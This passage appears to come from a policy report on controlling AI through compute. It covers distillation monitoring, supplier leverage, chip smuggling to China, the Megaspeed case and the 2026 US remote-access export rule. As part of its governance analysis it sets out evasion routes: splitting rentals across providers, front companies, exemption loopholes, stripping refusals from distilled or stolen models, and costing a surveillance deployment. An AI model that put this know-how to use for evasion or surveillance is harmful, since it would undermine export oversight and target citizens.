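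When a cloud company hosts the model, as AWS does on Bedrock, the developer may depend on that company to monitor use. If a distillation campaign uses both Anthropic's own interface and Bedrock, Anthropic and AWS can see all of it only by sharing what they know.

The developer usually can't see how its model is used in a private installation. The Pentagon could save every answer from Claude Gov and train a student model on them, and Anthropic would have no technical means of noticing. Sealed chips would not help, since they protect only the weights. The developer could build a limit on the number of answers into the installed program, but a large customer would probably refuse a limit low enough to hinder distillation. The developer must therefore rely on the contract and its choice of customer. Google reportedly accepted distillation as part of its deal with Apple.

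### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is especially valuable for training a student model because it shows the method as well as the result. By default, Anthropic shows only a summary of this reasoning, according to Inc. Russia. In Fable 5.1, the company also stopped new API accounts from altering the text that precedes the model's reasoning.

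Hiding a model's reasoning harms honest users. A programmer whose coding agent has deleted the wrong file would like to see why, and a safety researcher may want to check whether a model's reasoning matches its answer. A summary can leave out the step they need to see. Hiding the reasoning also does not always prevent distillation. Anthropic says that both Moonshot and DeepSeek got around it, and it does little against a distiller who uses the teacher as a grader, because the distiller then needs only the scores.

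The September advisory recommends that developers also alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Developers could reduce the depth of reasoning, reach correct results by different routes, add stylistic inconsistencies or switch the account to a weaker model. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would move to another account.

The secrecy is troubling because honest customers who are flagged by mistake would not know to complain. In the invented example, a developer that degraded every flagged account would give worse answers to nearly 20,000 of them. A hospital might rely on a shallower analysis than the one it paid for. The advisory recommends that developers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a developer may not recognise these users, because a test that sends thousands of similar questions looks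 a lot like distillation. SecureWorld adds that, now that the practice is public, any heavy user may wonder whether it is getting the real model.

Altered answers may not stay secret from a professional distiller for long either. The advisory itself says that Chinese companies have sophisticated ways of checking the quality of answers to detect such defences. They could compare answers from two accounts, while an ordinary customer usually has only one. Developers would do better to respond openly to weak suspicions, by asking for identification or temporarily lowering a usage limit, and to alter answers secretly only after an investigation has linked an account to a distillation campaign.

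## What bought or rented compute gives control over

Anyone who has distilled a model, stolen its weights or downloaded an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. Running a strong model takes dozens of chips, and training a new one takes tens of thousands. A company that owns enough chips can also rent them to a developer, which gives it the power to switch off the machines that serve the developer's customers. A leading developer's main suppliers provide hundreds of thousands of chips.

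### What it costs to run a model

Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could barely hold the model. A set of 32 is more practical because it leaves room for the text the model is processing.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in August 2026 that an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). At that price, renting 32 of them costs about $1,800 a day, or $660,000 a year.

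The faction from the first section wants to sort citizens' messages by political loyalty. Suppose it watches three million people who each send 20 messages a day, and each message takes 100 tokens to process. The faction must then process six billion tokens a day. If a set of 32 chips handles 20,000 tokens a second, it needs four sets, or 128 chips, and pays about $2.6 million a year, which is less than a dollar per citizen. The speed is an assumption, and halving it would nearly double the bill. Staff and message collection would cost extra.

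A smaller model would probably be enough. The version of Qwen with 32 billion weights fits on a single H100. If each chip processed 10,000 tokens a second, seven could do the whole job for about $144,000 a year.

The faction could also buy its hardware, so that it wouldn't depend on a provider. An Indonesian telecoms company paid about $100 million for 32 racks of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. That is about $3.1 million for each rack of 72 chips, which has roughly the computing power of the faction's 128 H100s. Ignoring electricity and the building, a rack would pay for itself in saved rent in little more than a year.

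An operation this small is easy to hide. At the same power use per chip as the 20,000-chip cluster described in the first section, 128 chips draw about 160 kilowatts, as much as perhaps 130 American households.

### What it takes to train a new model

A buyer who trains a model from scratch decides what it learns and which requests it refuses, and holds weights that nobody else has. If the buyer uses its own machines, it has all five powers. But training a model takes far more hardware than running one.

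A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the abandoned American control on weights would have begun to apply, would take 69 million chip-hours on H100s. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. At $2.35 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $160 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 29 days, while the faction's 128 chips would need more than 60 years.

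These figures cover one successful training run. A developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts, data and engineers, and the engineers are hard to hire. A rival developer that acquired only compute could therefore train a frontier model much sooner than a political faction that did the same.

### A supplier's leverage over a developer

In May 2026 Anthropic rented computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns a competing developer, xAI. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the terms from SpaceX's stock-market filing. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, for capacity at two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. IBTimes UK's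 *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic's own filings showed agreements worth up to $120.5 billion.

SpaceX can also take the capacity back if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity", according to NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026). If the clause exists in those words, its effect depends largely on who decides what counts as harm. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had previously called Claude "misanthropic" and "evil". However, SpaceX can end the deal for any reason with 90 days' notice, so it has little need for the clause.

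SpaceX might have a commercial reason to evict Anthropic. SpaceX trains its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, and tells investors that it needs many more AI chips than it can currently get. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) puts Anthropic's share at about 325,000 chips and reports that SpaceX wanted the freedom to reclaim them. But Anthropic provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue, so evicting it would be very expensive.

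Other contracts favour the customer. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google may end its contract with SpaceX, or take fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX misses a September delivery date by more than a month. Microsoft used to have a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first. Microsoft gave this up in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

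Companies disclose prices and notice periods because investors need them. They rarely disclose who may enter the data center or log in to the machines, though this access matters just as much for control over the model.

| What a supplier could do | What makes it harder | What the developer still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the machines or reclaim them | A long notice period; spare capacity elsewhere | Slower service, or none for some customers |
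| Copy the weights or read customers' requests | Sealed chips | Flaws in the chip; the supplier still sees how much traffic there is |
| Alter the model or replace it with another | Sealed chips; regular tests of the answers | On ordinary machines, a change that the tests miss |
| Raise the price, or serve its own model first | A fixed price and guaranteed capacity | New terms when the contract ends |

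Encryption cannot keep a machine running, and a contract mostly provides compensation after service stops. A court might order a supplier to restore service, but customers could leave before it ruled.

Using several suppliers is the best protection against a shutdown, provided the developer has spare capacity. A developer that uses 90% of its chips at busy times could lose a supplier with 10% of them and still serve everyone, but losing one with 40% would leave it able to handle only two-thirds of the requests. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Amazon and Google, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia, but engineers have to adapt software to each kind of chip before moving work to it.

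More suppliers also mean more copies of the weights and more technicians a buyer could bribe. A developer could reduce this risk by putting its best model only on sealed chips or with its most trusted suppliers, and using its other suppliers for older models.

A faction that bought a major compute supplier could threaten to cut off a developer's service, and on ordinary machines it could try to steal the weights, but it would not gain the right to direct the developer's model. The trusts and special shares that protect developers from takeover don't prevent this, because the supplier is a separate company. An investor who cannot buy Anthropic may therefore be able to buy one of its compute suppliers.

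### Renting chips in a third country

Since 2022, American export controls have stopped Chinese companies from freely buying Nvidia's best chips, but for years the companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Alex Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore's business school, compared this to barring someone from buying a Ferrari but letting him rent one.

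The Indonesian purchase mentioned above was part of such an arrangement. The Wall Street Journal reported that the buyer, Indosat, ordered the 2,300 chips after signing up INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai, as a customer. PC Gamer writes that the servers went to China, but also that export lawyers considered the arrangement legal. The lawyers' view would make much more sense if the servers stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely.

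By December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was using Blackwell chips in a data centre near Osaka. In autumn 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had leased about 100,000 advanced chips, in several South-East Asian data centres, from the American company Oracle for five years. The contract was worth about $7 billion, with roughly 30% due at the start.

Spread over five years, the price comes to about $1.60 per chip-hour, a third less than the H100 rate. Neither company confirmed the deal or said which chips it covered, so the comparison is rough. If the chips were H100s, Tencent could have completed about 60 training runs of 10²⁶ operations during the lease.

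Oracle cancelled the lease after American officials told it of their concerns, The Straits Times' *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says* reports. Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had meanwhile urged Tencent to support Chinese-made chips. It isn't clear which government's pressure mattered more. The rules at the time allowed the lease, according to 24 Chasa's *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма*, so officials could apparently end it without a formal order. Two weeks later, Washington announced a licence rule for such arrangements.

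Nvidia had also told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese companies. That still allowed them to have large Chinese customers. Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, kept their contracts with American suppliers.

Chinese companies use rented foreign chips especially for training, because Chinese chips are still weaker at it. Once a company has trained a model abroad, it can copy the weights home and run them on Chinese chips, so cancelling its lease would not take away models it has already trained. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had already trained models in overseas data centres.

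### Chips that pass through intermediaries

A buyer in China can also buy the chips themselves. Typically, a server maker sells servers containing the chips to a company outside China that appears to be the final customer. That company passes the servers to brokers, who resell them to buyers in China, where trading in these chips is legal.

American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million of it reached China in April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Buyers pay up to twice the original price to compensate intermediaries for their risk. One dealer's chips cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million.

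Chinese buyers also obtain restricted chips in small quantities. Scripps News reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has military ties and has been on the American blacklist since 2001, bought four of Nvidia's H200 chips for $250,000 in October 2026. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in seven months as part of much larger contracts.

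Unlike rented chips, smuggled ones come without a landlord who could end the lease.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. It began as part of a Chinese gaming company. In November 2023 an entity owned by Alice Huang, one of its executives, sold it to its current Singapore owner. Four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as an official cloud partner, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*.

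In January 2024 Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to a unit of Alibaba, an arrangement American rules allowed. Alibaba paid in June, and Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia. Also in June, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment as security to Apex, an Alibaba company in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. The United States opened an investigation the same year.

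In February 2025 Singapore began its own investigation into whether several companies had made false declarations when buying servers. On 24 June American export officials inspected Megaspeed, and Singapore's police impounded Alice Huang's passport. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list that month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, later testified that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let visiting Nvidia staff look at some boxes.

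In October, Nvidia said publicly that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips, but it did not mention the ban. Despite the ban, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 Blackwell chips through one of Nvidia's assembly partners in November 2025. Nvidia's general counsel has since indicated that the company may not have told these partners about the ban.

Bloomberg then compared trade records with Nvidia's own count. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia had recorded the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. After Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia visited separate warehouses and confirmed that some of the missing equipment was there, though an Nvidia official would not say how much.

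In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they didn't have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They returned her passport, and she left. The government made this public on 12 November, according to CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026). It had given her a stern warning and barred her from returning, because police believed she had knowingly played down her role in the company. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

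On 23 November the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diverting chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. A judgement of risk is a lower standard than a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and no government has charged the company.

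| Allegation | Evidence so far | Reply or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | The gap of about 50,000 chips | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing; Nvidia later found some of the equipment |
| Alibaba used Megaspeed to obtain restricted chips | Records of large payments by Apex for computing services | Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips; the records do not identify the final users |
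| Blackwell servers at a Shanghai data centre came from Megaspeed | Loan documents that place the servers at a site with ties to Alice Huang | Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted them |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Suspicions of American officials | China calls the claim groundless; American investigators had reached no conclusion by mid-November |

The payment records come from a Reuters review of Megaspeed's internal documents, which Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* summarises. The records cover contracts worth $13.3 billion. Two entries for Apex, a refundable deposit and an order, total $3.64 billion for more than 1,000 computing systems. The records are strong evidence that Alibaba wanted a lot of foreign computing power, but they don't show that any chips entered China.

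The loan documents place restricted chips in China. One borrower offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at the Shanghai site as collateral, and Bloomberg matched the rack's serial number to a manufacturer's warranty database, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. That borrower provides services to Megaspeed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang*, but nobody has shown how the rack reached Shanghai.

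Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, but maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted any, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

Experts disagree about how much the blacklisting will achieve. Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, argues that it lacks an extra designation needed to cover chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that another rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. If so, the blacklisting matters because officials will normally refuse Megaspeed a licence.

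### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The number of actual chips is lower, between about 211,000 and 1.09 million. CNN's report wrongly gives the H100-equivalent range as the number of chips smuggled in a single year.

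The middle estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI reached it by combining two calculations.

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 530,000 H100s have been smuggled into China. It started with allegations from indictments and news investigations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling.

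The other calculation starts with dealers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell, from about 200 to 12,000 a year. It then added chips that bypass dealers, for a total of about 700,000 chips.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible, with 25% as its middle value. If the known cases brought 130,000 H100-equivalents into China and made up 25% of all smuggling, the total would be 520,000. It would be 1.3 million if they made up 10%, and about 160,000 if they made up 80%.

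Supermicro and Megaspeed also account for nearly 90% of the alleged total, so the outcome of two investigations could change the estimate considerably. Epoch AI allowed for this by letting Megaspeed's contribution vary from zero to 50,000 chips. Its results are close to two earlier estimates, but these offer less support than independent estimates would, because one built on the other and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the same work.

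Epoch AI did not count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so its estimate understates the computing power available to them. The estimate also does not show how many smuggled chips any one buyer has. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. One such order would be more than enough for the faction's message sorting, but a developer would need hundreds of such orders to build a 100,000-chip cluster.

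## Customer checks and export licences for compute

A company that rents out chips can keep checking its customers, while one that sells chips can only check buyers before the sale. In 2023, researchers proposed that governments use this difference. The United States did so in November 2026, when it began requiring licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve large Chinese customers.

### Checking who rents the chips

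Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that American compute providers identify their largest customers, much as banks do. They argued that nobody can take back an exported chip or control its use, and that a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. By contrast, a customer can use a rented chip only while the provider allows access, and the provider knows how much each customer uses because it bills by the chip-hour. They therefore preferred checks to a blanket ban on Chinese customers, because they expected a ban to cause American providers to lose business while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

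The checks would apply to customers who used about as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. At the time, this would have covered only a handful of models. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below the threshold and a few to be far above it. A provider could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold and finish its checks before the customer reached it. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs.

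A customer above the threshold would name its directors and its beneficial owners, defined as anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or substantially controls it. It would also say broadly what it wanted the chips for and who else would use them. The provider would check the answers against public registers and keep records, but would report only high-risk customers to the US Commerce Department. Warning signs include being on the Entity List, money of unclear origin, heavy data traffic to or from a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. The government could then order the provider to suspend the customer.

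Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. A $500,000 fine for the Bank of Boston in 1985 led banks to file many more reports, but it also led customers to split more large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

A compute customer could similarly divide a project among several providers. The providers would have to compare their customer lists to notice, and competition law may restrict this. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. The technique would fail to match a customer who used a different company name with each provider, unless the providers had traced who owned those companies.

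### What a provider can see without reading the data

Cloud companies promise not to read their customers' code and data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws partly on interviews with six compute providers, concludes that cloud companies can still estimate the size of a computing job and probably recognise its type.

To estimate the size of a customer's computation, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, or about 10²⁵ at a more realistic 40%. The provider can therefore tell from its billing records alone that the customer did not complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations on those machines. Power use, traffic between machines and counters inside the chips can make the estimate more precise.

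The pattern of chip activity shows what type of job is running. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly steady level. The chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns but send and receive little over the internet. A model that serves the public receives requests and sends answers over the internet all day.

Researchers have trained software on such signals to distinguish between ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy. This would be harder in real data centres, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves under controlled conditions. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer can disguise a training run, but doing so wastes computing power, which is expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars.

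None of these signals shows what a model is used for. A faction using a model to sort citizens' messages by political loyalty would produce the same signals as any company running a language model on a hundred chips. Sealed chips might one day let a customer prove a particular fact, such as which data it used for training, without revealing anything else, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

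The checks are also weaker when the developer owns the data centre, as Google does. The company would then be reporting on itself, so *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

### The proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

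Unlike Egan and Heim's, the proposal covered even the smallest foreign customers and left out Americans. Critics said that checking all foreign customers would do little against hackers, would intrude on privacy and would make American providers less competitive.

The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the training reports. The identity checks could in principle have gone ahead, because they also rested on an order Trump had signed in 2021. The restrictions that followed came through export law instead.

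The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by warning companies that sell or use advanced AI chips. It told sellers to be suspicious of a cloud company that could not confirm its users were headquartered outside China, and of a data centre that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered. BIS also warned Americans that they might need its authorisation to help train AI models for companies headquartered in China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made licences for certain chips sold to China conditional on customer checks against unauthorised remote use.

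### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to the chips, not directly to the rental contract. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. It is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

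The listed countries are those under an American arms embargo, plus Macau. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 of the embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as belonging to a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the limit applies to all of a data centre's customers from listed countries combined. Two Chinese companies that each rented 400 H100s at the same site would together exceed it. BIS also counts linked data centres together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites that a network joins into a single pool of computing power.

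Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether companies or people from listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to have known of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. "Knowledge" also includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An exporter that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient that it will need one if it later serves listed companies above the limit.

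A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal in these countries. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part.

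The exemption for American companies does not cover the limit on remote access. Oracle could therefore receive chips at a data centre in Indonesia without a licence, as long as the exporter reported them, but it would need a licence to give Tencent access to more than 12 million TPP there.

Legal 500 reports that people who help evade the rule may be added to the Entity List and temporarily barred from receiving American exports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

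### What 758 chips can do

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 TPP. The limit of 12 million TPP therefore equals about 758 H100s. Newer Blackwell chips each have more than twice as much TPP, so fewer than 400 would reach the limit. According to WilmerHale, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the new limit without a licence, as a small order.

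At 40% of full speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 8 × 10²³ a month. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years at that rate. Using 8-bit arithmetic could at best halve that time.

| Job | What it needs | On 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | About 69 million chip-hours | More than ten years |
| Repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3, a strong model from late 2024 | About 2.8 million chip-hours on a similar chip | About five months |
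| Fine-tune s1, the model that learned from 1,000 examples | 16 chips for 26 minutes | Possible with 2% of the chips |
| Serve Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 32 chips for each copy | 23 copies, producing about 40 billion tokens a day |
| Sort three million citizens' messages by loyalty | 128 chips | Possible with a sixth of the chips |

The last two rows use the previous section's assumption that 32 chips process 20,000 tokens a second. If an average user needs 20,000 tokens a day, 23 copies of K3 could serve about two million people.

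Under the limit, a Chinese developer needs a licence to train a new frontier model or run a very popular one at a single foreign data centre. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, makes the same point about large deployments.

The limit does not stop smaller jobs, including some that matter for control. A company that has downloaded, distilled or stolen a model can use the permitted chips to remove the model's refusals and run it for many users. A lower limit would catch more of these jobs but also cover many more ordinary businesses. A provider also could not tell a harmful job on 100 chips from a harmless one.

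### Hard cases

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. Each rental is below the limit. Together the 7,500 chips could in theory complete the 10²⁶ run in about a year, but they would have to exchange data constantly, and ordinary internet connections between distant sites would slow them down badly. Sites connected well enough to train one model might also count as linked, but a provider could add up the rentals only if it knew about the other nine.

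Splitting compute across sites works much better for running a finished model than for training one. Each site can hold its own copies and answer its own users without exchanging anything with the others, so the sites would probably not be linked. The rule is therefore less effective when a buyer splits up the running of a model than when it splits up training.

The rule also covers a customer acting for someone else. If a Singapore-owned company rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a firm in Shenzhen, the rentals count as computing power for the Shenzhen firm. The exporter or data centre is responsible if it knows about the arrangement, ignores strong signs of it or fails to get answers. A front company with real owners, a plausible project and consistent paperwork could still pass the checks. Katten advises data centres to write contracts that forbid resale and let them audit customers,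 which at least gives them grounds to end the lease later.

Companies that provide models to a listed company also count as intermediaries. Taken literally, this might include an American developer whose API serves a Chinese-owned subsidiary from a data centre in Europe. It is unclear how BIS would decide what share of the data centre's computing power was "for" that one customer.

The licence requirement also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips in 2024 for local customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centres that already serve listed companies in "significant volume" must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant volume", though 12 million TPP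 is a reasonable guess.

Some data centres may have been breaking an older rule without realising it. BIS now says that chips supplied on behalf of a Chinese company always needed a licence, including chips for a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that read the older rule more narrowly to report themselves.

Using chips from outside the United States does not necessarily avoid the rule. American export law covers many foreign-made chips whose makers used American technology, and according to National Law Review, they stay covered when built into a foreign server. In 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate American rules for this reason. A chip made entirely without American technology would be outside the rule. A data centre that used Huawei's chips despite the warning would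 be hard to punish if it needed nothing from American suppliers, but Huawei cannot yet make enough chips even for Chinese developers.

The simplest gap is in the United States. According to ChinaTalk, the rule covers only data centres abroad, so it does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. For now, a Chinese company may face stricter limits in Malaysia than in Virginia, though the US government can supervise American providers more easily than foreign ones.

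### The exemption for recommendation systems

The rule does not apply if a listed company uses the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content, as online shops and video apps do. The system must not generate anything new, such as text or video. The exporter must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and how the exporter checked it.

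This could exempt a great deal of computing power. Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, warned that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs two of the largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably TikTok's owner ByteDance. ByteDance also develops generative models, and the same chips can rank videos or generate them. A provider would have to work out the use from the chips' activity or trust the customer.

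The official text is also inconsistent. According to Katten, the rule exempts recommender systems, but its introduction says that data centres serving them need a licence after 90 days.

### Is renting out a chip an export?

The best argument against the rule comes from BIS, which once advised companies that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export rules, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The customer in Shenzhen receives the results of calculations run on a chip that stays in Johor. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote use, which suggests that BIS doubted whether it already had the power. Congress has not passed the bill.

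The government answers that it is still regulating chips. It already requires licences for goods going to a prohibited use, and it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). If a chip has already arrived and its use changes from permitted to prohibited, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence like any other transfer.

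The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user, so a transfer can take place without the chip moving. This makes the government's position stronger than it may sound. The position seems strongest for new shipments, where an exporter sends a chip abroad knowing what it is for. It is weaker when a data centre keeps its old chips, runs them as before and signs a new customer, because a court might decide that the data centre is still the end user and that only its service has changed.

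Even if a court rejected that part of the rule, BIS could refuse new chips to a data centre that served the wrong customers. Most large providers need a steady supply of new chips, so many would probably comply anyway.

### How much Chinese computing power is at stake

Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad vary. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk estimated the share at about a fifth in November 2026, after estimating it at more than a third in April.

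Rented chips matter more for training because they tend to be in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide about a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. In its model, each additional tenth of this rented power that the rule stops delays the growth of China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028, and the headline estimate is a six-month delay. The delay in model quality would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can compensate through distillation and better algorithms.

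The rule's effect depends largely on which licences BIS grants. BIS will decide each application on its merits, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS has not said what factors it will consider. Shortly before the rule, BIS returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in South-East Asia without acting on them. ChinaTalk calculates that these chips would have added about as much computing power as China already rents.

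ChinaTalk nevertheless doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided. Intermediaries such as Megaspeed can also make it hard to establish who ends up using the chips.

### Checking where a chip is

A trusted server can help to verify where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within five milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor but not in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or an indirect cable can also cause a delay. The method fails if someone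 extracts the key from the chip.

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The November 2026 rule relies instead on customer checks and written records. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These figures could reveal a site that had imported many more chips than its power supply could run.

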